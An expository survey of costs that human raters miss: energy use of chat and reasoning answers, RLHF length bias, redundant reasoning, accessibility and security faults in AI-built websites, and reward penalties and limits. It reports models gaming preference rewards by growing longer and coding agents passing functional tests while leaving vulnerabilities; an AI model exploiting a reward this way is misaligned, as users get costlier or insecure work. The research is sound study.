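A language model produces text one token at a time, and the chips have to run the model's network again for each token. Generating twice as many tokens therefore takes at least twice as much computing. A rater who compares two finished answers can't see how much electricity or chip time each one took, even by checking the facts in them.

When the reward leaves out energy use, training increases that use on average only if answers that take more energy tend to earn higher rewards. Longer answers take more energy, and raters tend to prefer them, so training can increase consumption without any rater choosing to use more.

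Reasoning models make it harder to guess how much electricity and computing time an answer took. They write out long reasoning before they answer, and chat interfaces usually hide or shorten this text. Two answers of equal length on the screen can therefore differ by thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Longer answers win

The classic evidence on length comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which applied RLHF to small, 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three sets of preferences. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the paper grouped answers by length in steps of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

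| Source of preferences | Tokens per answer, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT) | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Upvotes on technical answers (Stack) | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| AI-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD) | 59 → 94 | 27% |

With the human choices, almost all the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Length mattered less for the technical answers, perhaps because they were already close to the length limit.

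The team then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. The length-trained model averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the ordinary one. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a preference rate of 48%. So length alone didn't determine the judges' preferences, and most of the extra tokens from ordinary RLHF seem to have added very little to the preference rate.

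The bias toward long answers was hard to remove. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the general-question data by length, the reward model stopped favouring long answers, but its accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. A direct penalty on length stopped training from working on two of the three datasets. On the third, it cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the AI judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF answers only 44% of the time. Rescaling the reward during training worked better on the general questions, where it cut answers from 230 tokens to 128 and the judges liked them almost as much.

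Public rankings show the same taste for length. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

The fit estimates γ along with the models' strengths, so a model no longer gets credit for winning by being long. The γ for length was 0.249, eight times the largest γ for any kind of formatting. Adjusting for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Adjusting for length alone moved Grok-2 mini to 15th.

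Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern among people using a chat application for their own purposes. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

These adjustments may go too far, because a longer answer can also be more complete, and LMSYS acknowledges that its data can't separate length from completeness. Their effect on energy use is also limited, because they remove the reward for length without rewarding models that reach the same quality with fewer tokens.

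### Reasoning past the answer

Developers train much of a model's long hidden reasoning on problems where a program checks the answer, so human raters are not its main cause. But the reward from these checks, like a rater's choice, does not account for the computing used to reach the answer.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured redundant reasoning in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* They collected 1,880 correct solutions to maths problems from four open reasoning models. They cut each solution off after its first step, its second step and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They counted every step after the earliest correct answer as redundant. Depending on the model and the problem set, 61% to 93% of steps were redundant. Even on the hardest competition problems, 46% to 85% were.

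These percentages overstate what a model could save, because the researchers knew the right answers and the model did not. The method counts any checking after a correct answer as redundant, even if that answer was a lucky guess. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses a more robust test. It samples new answers at each cut-off point, finds where accuracy first peaks, and counts the tokens produced after that. It also measures how much accuracy the model loses by continuing.

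Zhai and colleagues prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, no finite expected amount of reasoning is optimal. Intuitively, another step carries no penalty and might help. In practice, however, accuracy often rises with reasoning length and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). A reward for correctness would then favor stopping near the peak, not at the earlier point where further gains in accuracy become too small to justify the electricity.

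The obvious fix is to charge for tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version:

reward = 1 − γ × (number of tokens) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The invented figures below show why the size of γ matters.

| Question and reasoning length | Chance of being correct | Expected reward, γ = 0.00002 | Expected reward, γ = 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 2,000 tokens | 90% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
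| Easy, 10,000 tokens | 95% | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Hard, 2,000 tokens | 30% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Hard, 10,000 tokens | 60% | 0.48 | 0.12 |

With the smaller penalty, the best policy answers easy questions briefly and works longer on hard ones. With the larger penalty, it answers both briefly, and its accuracy on hard questions drops from 60% to 30%. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simple penalties often do lower accuracy, partly because they are poorly matched to question difficulty. *PACE* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which outputs shrink and performance suffers, as "length collapse". *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that a penalty on total length also penalizes necessary steps as much as pointless ones.

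More selective penalties can save tokens without this loss. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) penalises only particular tokens that tend to prolong reasoning. The table shows averages for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five tests of maths, science and programming:

| Version of the model | Accuracy, without and with the penalty | Tokens, without and with the penalty |
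|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.5% → 50.7% | 11,200 → 10,100 |
| Compressed | 37.8% → 39.7% | 15,000 → 11,800 |

The accuracy gains are small, but there was no sign of a loss. Developers compress models so that each token takes less energy, but without the penalty, the compressed version used a third more tokens and got fewer answers right. A developer who measured only energy per token would have missed the increase in tokens.

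### What the meter includes

Published figures for the energy of a chat answer differ widely, often because researchers measured different things. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) measures the energy that graphics chips (GPUs) use to run open models under realistic conditions, in which a chip works on many requests at once. AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard, also measures only GPU energy but runs one request at a time. This makes models easier to compare, but it leaves the chip partly idle, so the energy per answer is higher than in a busy data centre.

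In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the host computers' processors and memory used 0.06, idle reserve machines used 0.02, and cooling and other overhead used 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gave 0.10 Wh. Neither total includes the user's device, the internet connection or the energy used to train the model.

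| Measurement | Boundary | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| ML.ENERGY, Qwen 3 32B, chat | GPU, many requests at once | 0.026 Wh |
| ML.ENERGY, Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | GPU, many requests at once | 0.61 Wh |
| AI Energy Score, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, ordinary class | GPU, one request at a time | 0.018 Wh |
| AI Energy Score, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, reasoning class | GPU, one request at a time | 9.5 Wh |
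| Google, median Gemini prompt | Data centre | 0.24 Wh |

The ML.ENERGY figures come from *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 models. In chat, Qwen 3 32B produced 627 tokens per answer at 0.151 joules each. On graduate-level science questions with reasoning switched on, it produced 7,035 tokens per answer at 0.312 joules each. The energy per token doubled because long outputs take up memory, so the chip can handle fewer requests at once. An answer with 11 times as many tokens therefore used 23 times as much energy. The science questions were also harder, so reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole difference.

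In AI Energy Score's tests, reasoning increased energy use about 500-fold for Phi-4-reasoning-plus but only 46-fold for the small Qwen3-0.6B. The average increase across the models studied was 30-fold, according to Fortune (2025). Because the increase varies so much between models, no single multiplier can be safely applied to a model that hasn't been measured.

To produce its figure of 0.24 Wh, Google's team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small share of prompts, including some with very high token counts, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. This method is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give the total energy used. The energy used for long reasoning could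 also rise sharply without changing the median.

Newer company figures are scarce. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, October 2026) still relied on Google's 0.24 Wh and on the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025. Altman did not explain what that number included. The September 2026 version of Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models by matching them to open ones that researchers can measure. But it assigns every model the same number of tokens, so its estimates leave out differences in wordiness, including any caused by a bias towards length.

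### A million answers

If preference training adds 130 tokens to each chat answer, as it did with the human choices in 2023, the extra text takes 19.6 joules at the 0.151 joules per token that Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 32B. Elsworth and colleagues suggest multiplying chip energy by 1.72 to cover the rest of the data centre. The second column shows the same calculation for the difference between the chat and reasoning answers in the previous table.

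| | Longer chat answer | Reasoning instead of chat |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens per answer | 130 | 6,408 |
| Extra GPU energy per answer | 19.6 J | 2,097 J |
| GPU energy per million answers | 5.5 kWh | 583 kWh |
| Data centre energy per million answers | 9.4 kWh | 1,002 kWh |

Adolf puts a German household's electricity use at 3,000 to 3,500 kWh a year. A million of the longer chat answers would therefore use about as much electricity as one household uses in a day, and the reasoning for a million answers would use nearly four months' worth. At a billion answers a day, the reasoning would need a constant supply of about 42 megawatts.

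The factor of 1.72 comes from Google's chips and buildings. Other operators may have more overhead, but the gap between the columns is too large for that to matter much. Length bias in visible text is well documented, but the extra text uses little electricity. Hidden reasoning uses far more, and a rater can notice it only from the wait.

### The provider's bill

Energy use in chat differs from motor heat in a robot video because somebody already measures it and pays for it. A company that runs a chat service buys the chips and the electricity, so waste reduces its profit even if no rater penalises it.

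This incentive seems to work. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to model improvements and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. Google didn't need to show raters an energy reading to achieve this. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI advertises lower token use, which also suggests that customers care about the cost.

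Developers who build products on these models usually pay by the token, including for hidden reasoning, so verbosity raises their bills, but they can often limit it. Willison quotes Google's announcement that developers using Gemini 2.5 Flash could turn reasoning off or set a budget for it, trading off quality, cost and delay. Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee have much less reason to economise.

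Users can see how long an answer takes, but delay is an unreliable guide to energy use. Chung and colleagues found that processing more requests together can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, while making each user wait longer. Adding chips usually made answers faster, but nearly always used more energy for the same number of simultaneous requests. A provider that speeds up answers in response to complaints may therefore use more electricity.

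Users may not object to waiting. In Scale AI's data, slower answers were more likely to win, after adjustment for length and formatting. The company suspects that people see a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The slower answers may also have been better in some way that the adjustment missed, but the result gives little support to the assumption that users' impatience will limit computing time.

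Extra computing is often worth the cost. Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended reasoning and found that reasoning helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, which were much more common. It makes sense to use extra tokens where they help, and a provider has a financial reason to do so. It also has a reason to knowingly pay for tokens that don't help, if longer answers attract enough subscribers to cover the expense.

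University of Michigan's *Power-hungry AI* describes a website that tests whether users would accept it too. A visitor compares two answers and picks one before the site reveals which model used more energy. The visitor can then decide whether the better answer was worth the difference in energy, like the rater who sees the energy meter after the robot video.

### Costs outside the bill

The provider pays for electricity, but not for all the harm from generating it. Emissions affect people who may never use the service, and pressure on local water supplies and power grids can affect them too. A provider that saves electricity for its own reasons can also reduce this harm, but it has no financial reason to go further unless a tax, a regulation or its own commitments create one.

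Estimated emissions depend heavily on the carbon figure assigned to the electricity. Based on the grids where it operates, Google's electricity produced 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh in 2024. Elsworth and colleagues use 94 grams, after subtracting the clean energy the company buys. The extra reasoning in the example would therefore emit about 94 kg per million answers using Google's method and 346 kg using the grid figure. It would emit 641 kg if the electricity came from on-site gas generation, which the CLEER dashboard assumes by default, at 640 grams per kWh. The provider could pay the same for electricity in all three cases.

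Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, is similarly incomplete because it covers cooling at the data centre but not the water power plants use to generate the electricity. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers put the full figure far higher.

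## Websites judged in the browser

A person judging a web application in a browser can click the buttons, fill in the forms and see what breaks. But this doesn't show whether a blind person could use the page or whether an attacker could break into it.

WebDev Arena collected more than 80,000 judgements of this kind. The organisation behind Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena and now Arena, launched the site in December 2024. A user typed a request, such as a simple chess game, and two models each wrote an application. The user tried both and voted for the better one, or marked the pair as a tie or as both bad. The organisation ranked the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

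The votes reflected more than looks. In 18% of them the user chose "both bad", often because the code failed to compile or the application couldn't install the software it needed, which left a blank page that users would notice. Arena also found fewer ties than in Chatbot Arena (26% against 35%), and concluded that web applications are easier to tell apart than chat answers.

Other faults were unlikely to affect a vote. Each application ran in its own isolated virtual machine, where a security hole could do no harm because nobody was attacking it. The site's standing instructions were for models to act as expert engineers with a talent for design, keep the colours consistent and space things out nicely, with no mention of accessibility or security.

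LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* introduces Code Arena, the site's successor. Models now work as agents that plan, create files and revise them, and voters can open the source code beside the running application. LMArena wants votes to reflect whether the application works, how usable it is and how well it matches the request, as well as design and taste. Usability includes responsiveness, so a voter may mark down a page that feels slow. But a page that feels quick on a developer's laptop may still be slow on an old phone with a weak signal. The source view helps only voters who know what to look for and take the time to read the code.

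### Running the code before voting

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that people can't judge code reliably without running it, so they built a similar site for many kinds of program. Users could run each program, interact with the result and edit the code. In five months the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations. The team kept 4,731 votes from sessions that had at least two exchanges and in which the code was run.

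They then had 15 AI models predict these votes, first from the code alone and then with screenshots, error logs or other results from running it. Thirteen of the 15 did better with the results. The table shows four of them:

| AI judge | Agreement with votes, code only | With results of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
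| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

There were three possible verdicts, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

This is indirect evidence about human raters, because nobody compared people who had run the code with people who hadn't. The voters had seen the programs running, and the screenshots gave the AI judges part of the same view. The judges could therefore have agreed with the voters more often because they were responding to the same appearances, not because they were better at recognising good code. Running a program doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, since some of the students mentioned earlier, in the discussion of chat answers, tested incorrect programs and still accepted them.

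The site displayed the two results only when both models had finished, because Zhuo and colleagues didn't want voters to favour the faster one. That is sensible for comparing quality, but it removes the rough clue to computing time that chat users get from waiting.

### A polished game that crashes

Running an application also reveals a fault only if the voter tries the part that fails. The automatic tester in *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to be more thorough. It records which parts of the program have run, and when it stops making progress, a second model suggests how to reach the rest. AI judges then score the application's looks from screenshots and its usability from the record of the test.

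The team tested 6,273 applications built by 17 models. Among individual applications, the correlation between looks and usability was only 0.36, so looks accounted for about 13% of the variation in usability. Looks correlated about as weakly with whether the application met the user's requirements (0.32). When the team averaged the scores for each model, the correlation between looks and usability rose to 0.85. Models that make attractive pages also tend to make usable ones, but a voter choosing between two particular pages can't infer much about their usability from their appearance.

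In 197 pairs from an internal copy of Code Arena at the Chinese company Tencent, human voters still chose the application with the tester's higher overall score 85.3% of the time. Looks make up a third of that score, so some of the agreement may come from shared taste.

Voter and tester disagreed on only one of the 50 pairs with the widest gaps in score, a Sudoku game. One version had a polished page but crashed when the user entered the game, while the other looked sparse but worked. The voter preferred the one that crashed, and a panel of six reviewers who checked and corrected the votes left that choice unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that one can't tell from a vote how the voter weighed looks against function. The voter may also never have tried to play.

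### Missing labels

Anyone who starts the Sudoku game can discover the crash, but a sighted person using a mouse may never notice a fault that makes a page useless to someone else.

Many blind people use a *screen reader*, a program that reads a page aloud from its code. Suppose a recipe form has the word "Servings" printed above an empty box. A sighted user connects the two by their position, but a screen reader needs the connection in the code, usually as a label attached to the box. Without one, the user may hear that there is a box to type in but not what belongs there. The page can look exactly the same whether or not the code includes this label.

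*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such faults are. Vibe coding means telling an AI agent what the software should do and accepting the result with little or no inspection of the code. Three coding agents, running four models, built 90 websites for the study: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. The prompts described the features and left the implementation to the agents.

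A script then opened pages and filled in forms on each site, as a visitor would. At set points, three automatic checkers compared the page with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard reference for accessible websites. Separate tests checked whether the features worked.

Eighty of the 90 sites got a perfect score for function, but none was fully accessible. The average site had 80.43 faulty interface elements, such as buttons, boxes or pieces of text, and the count ranged from 2 to 425. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels. Eight planners had buttons with no name, and 25 of the travel journals had faults in their charts.

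The team also gave each site an accessibility score:

score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB)/2)

VP is the share of the site's elements that are faulty, and CB is the share of the checkable WCAG criteria that the site violates at least once. The average score was 88.33. A site scores about 88 even if 14% of its elements are faulty and it violates 9% of the criteria, which are roughly typical values.

Three blind testers tried one site from each project, all from the best-scoring quarter. They still reported ten, seven and five problems with the meal planner, where the checkers had flagged 15 elements. The travel journal had 25 flagged elements, but the testers reported only two or three problems. Some of the flagged faults were in colour contrast, which makes no difference to someone listening to the page. The number of flagged elements is therefore a poor measure of how much trouble a particular person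 will have.

### Grey text in plain view

Poor contrast is on the screen for every rater to see. WCAG measures the contrast between text and its background as follows:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance, or brightness, of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white has a contrast of 21. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5, but the grey #999999 reaches only about 2.8 on white. A rater with good eyesight and a bright screen can read this grey easily and may even like its restrained look, while someone with poor eyesight may not be able to read it at all.

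All 90 sites failed the contrast criterion, with an average of 63 failing elements each, more than three quarters of all the faulty elements. The failures tended to recur in less prominent parts of a page, such as dates, table headings, captions and navigation tabs. Huq and colleagues suspect that one badly chosen colour can be repeated throughout a site. If so, a developer could fix dozens of faults by changing one line of code.

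Someone checking whether a meal planner works can overlook poor contrast on the page, just as the radiologists searching for nodules looked at the gorilla without noticing it. But a program can calculate contrast exactly from the colours in the page's code, without judging what the page is for.

The agents could have run such a program, but none of the 90 runs included an accessibility check, even though the agents spent nearly half of their recorded actions checking their work. Accessibility was mentioned in 39 of the 81 runs that had readable summaries of the model's reasoning.

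The choice of model mattered more than the agent or the amount of reasoning. Sites by Anthropic's Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85 for accessibility, while those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 84.77, the lowest of the four models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best-looking applications of all 17 models by a wide margin. The accessibility averages are based on only nine sites per model, and the two teams used different tasks, but the comparison still gives developers good reason not to assume that an attractive page is accessible.

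### Better contrast, broken features

Huq and colleagues next tested two *Skills*, which are files of instructions that an agent can load while it works. One covered accessibility in general, and the other covered colour contrast and included scripts for measuring it. The team chose 24 of the original combinations of project, agent and model, and rebuilt each site with each Skill.

| Average over 24 sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
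|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements failing on contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Tokens used | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both Skills raised the accessibility score by about 4 points, but no site became fully accessible. With the general Skill, 19 sites improved and 5 got worse. Some of this variation is chance, since the best and worst of three runs of the same set-up differed by an average of 6.6 points, but the average gain across all 24 pairs was statistically significant.

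The general Skill also cut functional correctness by 19 points. The meal planner's score fell most, from 93.06 to 62.50. Huq and colleagues don't establish why. Similar losses have appeared in other studies that added requirements for style or security, and an agent with a long list of accessibility rules may give less attention to the features. A user who asked for a meal planner might reasonably prefer the original.

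The contrast Skill did much less damage. It cut contrast failures by about two thirds, while functional correctness fell by 3 points, within the normal variation between runs. Under the omitted-attribute model, poor contrast therefore looks more like drift than a trade-off with function. There could still be a trade-off with looks if people vote for pale text because they find it elegant, but nobody has measured this.

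Some repairs introduced new faults. With the general Skill, several agents gave buttons more descriptive names for screen readers that no longer matched the words on the screen. This causes trouble for people who control a computer by voice, because they say the words they can see. The original sites had the same fault in places. One catalogue's main button displayed the name of the site, but its name in the code was "Go to course catalog".

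The blind testers also tried three sites built with the general Skill. In nine comparisons with the originals, they reported fewer problems with the Skill version in five, the same number in three and more in one. Building a site took 53% more tokens with the general Skill and 41% more with the contrast Skill.

### Working code that an attacker can use

A blind person notices a missing label as soon as they open the page, but ordinary visitors can miss a security hole for years, because it matters only when someone sends the program input it wasn't designed to handle.

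Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested how often coding agents leave such holes. They took 150 real vulnerabilities in web applications and other software, removed the vulnerable code from each project, and asked an agent to write the missing code. They did this for each vulnerability at three scales (a function, whole files, and a larger part of the project), which gave 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security.

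The team then ran two sets of hidden tests on each program: functional tests, which used the software normally and checked the results, and security tests, which carried out an attack and checked whether it succeeded. To validate the tests, the team ran both sets on the original vulnerable code, which had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and on the repaired code, which had to pass both. Experts rewrote existing tests that only searched the program's text, since a program could pass some of those by including the right comment.

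The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1%, and the others on 16.4% to 24.7%. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced a solution that was both working and secure.

In one attempt, the Kimi-K3 model was asked to write a service that imports data from uploaded files. It read the surrounding code, wrote the service and 33 checks of its own, and fixed a fault that the checks revealed. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded files with a standard tool in its default mode, which lets a file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used the tool's safe mode and passed every test. Someone importing ordinary files would see no difference between the safe and unsafe versions.

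Wu and colleagues also repeated the tasks with four of the models after adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working, without and with the reminder | Working and secure, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
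| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

Three of the models could evidently write more secure code than they did without the reminder. Unlike the general accessibility Skill, the reminder hardly affected whether the code worked. But even with it, nearly half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs were vulnerable.

The remaining failures were concentrated in certain kinds of weakness. Without the reminder, the six models together secured 34.3% of the tasks about memory errors but only 0.7% of those about exposing private information. Memory errors can often be prevented with a local check that careful programmers write anyway. Preventing exposure requires deciding who should see what, which the instructions didn't specify. A general request for secure code doesn't settle that either, and the reminder made little difference to these tasks.

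These rates don't apply to software in general, because the team chose places where a human programmer had already made a serious mistake, and favoured the harder ones. But each security test checks for only one known vulnerability, so a program that passes may contain others.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025, found a similar gap on an earlier benchmark of 186 tasks from Python projects. The set-up with the most working solutions, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, got 57% of tasks working but only 11.8% both working and secure, even with a general reminder about security. Having the agent first identify the likely weaknesses raised the share that were both working and secure to 14.5%, but lowered the share that worked by 7 percentage points. The tasks and models differ too much from those of Wu and colleagues to measure progress by comparing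 the two results.

One of the insecure solutions was a password check for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent's code responded immediately when an account had no usable password, instead of taking the usual time. An attacker could use the response times to work out which usernames existed. The difference is detectable in the browser, but the reply is only slightly quicker, so nobody logging in would notice it.

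### Do people vote for hidden faults?

None of these studies traced the faults to human votes. They tested finished models without comparing training methods, and the faults have other plausible causes. Models learn from code that people wrote, much of which is inaccessible or insecure. Wu and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. A model could do that even if no rater had preferred it. In that case, votes based on appearance would at most have failed to correct the problem.

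The closest evidence on the votes themselves comes from *ArtifactsBench* (2025), which compares an AI judge's ranking of models with the ranking from WebDev Arena votes. The judge ranked OpenAI's o3-mini slightly higher than the voters did. *ArtifactsBench* attributes the difference to the model's robust, extensible code and its runtime performance, strengths "that human preference may underweight". The difference is small and involves only one model, and the comparison didn't test this explanation.

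When asked, people say they care about some of these qualities. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had staff at a partner company rank nine aspects of a web application by importance. The researchers converted 141 usable replies into weights, where equal importance would give each aspect 11.1%. Performance, meaning how efficiently a page loads and displays, received 11.5%. Accessibility, which here includes working on phones and in different browsers, received 9.9%, and visual quality 9.0%. If arena voters have similar priorities, a vote for the prettier of two pages may reflect what they could see more than what they value. But these weights come from employees' answers to a questionnaire, and people can overstate their concern for accessibility when asked about it.

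The same benchmark measures these qualities directly. GPT-5-High ranked first overall among 14 systems but last for accessibility. The two systems that worked as agents tended to build more complex pages with material from the internet, which lowered their performance and accessibility scores. If voters prefer such pages, their votes would favour slower and less accessible websites, but this is a guess because Liu and colleagues did not collect votes on the pages.

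No published study seems to compare arena votes with accessibility or loading time, although one would be fairly easy to do. LMArena stores the applications from Code Arena along with the votes, so researchers could run accessibility checkers and loading tests on each pair and see whether the winners had more faults than the losers. If they did, training on the votes would tend to make the faults more common. To find out how much the votes have contributed to these faults, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, one with the votes and one without, and run the same checks on the websites they build.

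## Adding measured costs to the reward

An energy meter or an accessibility checker gives a developer a number that raters couldn't supply. The developer can subtract that number from the reward, set a limit on it, or show it to the raters and let them take it into account.

### Subtracting a penalty

With a penalty, the system trains on:

total reward = r(x) − w × c(x)

Here r(x) is the reward model's score for output x, c(x) is the measured cost, and the weight w is how much score one unit of cost is worth. The thermal reward for the Go2 robot includes such a penalty, with predicted temperature as the cost.

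In the two-gait example, gait A scored 3.0 on video and used 100 J, while gait B scored 3.1 and used 300 J. The table also includes a robot that stands still, which scores 0 and uses no energy.

| Weight per joule | Gait A | Gait B | Standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2.98 | 3.04 | 0 | B |
| 0.001 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 0 | A |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | −2.9 | 0 | A |
| 0.04 | −1.0 | −8.9 | 0 | Standing still |

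Gait A is the best choice for weights between 0.0005 and 0.03. Below 0.0005 the best choice is gait B, and above 0.03 it is standing still. In this example, the developer can therefore be wrong by a large factor and still get the right gait. A real robot can choose from a whole range of gaits, so its energy use would shift more gradually as the weight changed.

A weight that works with one reward model may not work with another. The spread of Bradley–Terry scores depends on how consistently raters choose, so noisier raters could shrink the fitted difference between the gaits from 0.1 to 0.05. The switch from B to A would then happen at a weight of 0.00025, and a weight of 0.0004 would now select A rather than B, even though the robot and the meter had not changed.

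When the developer adds the penalty also matters. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start with a *prior reward*, a best guess available before training, and fit a correction so that the sum of the two predicts people's choices. In one experiment, they gave the prior reward the wrong sign, but a simulated robot arm still learned to press a button every time because the correction learned to invert the prior.

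That is useful when the prior's guess is wrong, but it would be harmful if the prior were an energy penalty and the raters couldn't see energy. With a weight of 0.005, the penalty puts gait B behind by 1.0. To match the raters' choices, the correction would have to put B ahead by 1.1, which cancels the penalty. A developer should therefore fit the reward model before subtracting the penalty.

### Setting a limit

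The developer can instead ask for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost at or below a limit, d. The usual method introduces a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as a weight that adjusts itself during training. The policy maximises:

average r(x) − λ × (average c(x) − d)

After each round, the developer updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured average cost − d))

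The step size, η, controls how fast λ changes. If the cost is over the limit, λ rises, which strengthens the policy's incentive to reduce the cost. If the cost is under the limit, λ falls.

Suppose the limit is 150 J, λ starts at 0 and η is one millionth. The robot begins with gait B, which is 150 J over the limit, so λ rises by 0.00015 each round. After four rounds it reaches 0.0006, and the robot switches to gait A. Gait A is 50 J under the limit, so λ then falls by 0.00005 each round until B becomes the better choice again. In the long run the robot uses B in a quarter of the rounds, for an average of exactly 150 J.

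A limit on average energy use still allows some runs to use 300 J. If 300 J could damage the robot, the limit has to apply to every run. With a limit as loose as 350 J, λ would stay at zero and the robot would have no incentive to use less energy.

Limits make most sense when harm begins at a threshold, such as the temperature at which a motor shuts down. Penalties suit costs where every unit does some harm. The developer can also put the limit on the task instead of the cost. Bohez and colleagues, for example, required a robot to reach a minimum task reward and then minimised its control effort.

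### Who should choose the weight

The weight on a measured cost sets how much that cost counts relative to whatever the raters judged, and the right weight depends on how people will use the robot. With a 30,000 J battery, gait A covers 900 m and gait B covers 310 m. An owner who needs range should want A, while one who races the robot over ten metres next to a charger should want B. The electricity bill would hardly matter to either owner, because at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour the extra 200 J costs less than two thousandths of a cent.

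A developer would therefore be wrong to fix one weight for everyone. It might be better to train policies at several weights, publish the distance and energy for each, and let owners choose. Developers often tune weights by hand, and if they do so by watching the robot until it looks right, they are again judging by appearance.

Owners are poor judges of costs that fall on other people. Both the buyer and the maker of a car benefit from giving little weight to exhaust fumes that others breathe. It makes sense for a government to limit such costs, as the United States does for car emissions.

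### Stiff hands

Even with an accurate meter and a sensible aim, a penalty can ruin the task. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* tested this on simulated robot hands with tasks such as passing an object from one hand to the other. To the ordinary task reward, the researchers added:

penalty = 0.01 × (sum of squared torques) + 0.02 × (sum of torque × joint speed)

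They scaled both weights to the size of each task's reward. For comparison, they also tuned policies with a reward model trained on people's judgements of which hand movements looked more human. The table gives success rates:

| Task | Original reward | With penalties | With human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing and catching | 74% | 63% | 62% |
| Handing over an object | 83% | 78% | 79% |
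| Twisting a bottle cap | 63% | 0% | 58% |
| Handling a pen | 66% | 38% | 78% |
| Average | 71% | 45% | 69% |

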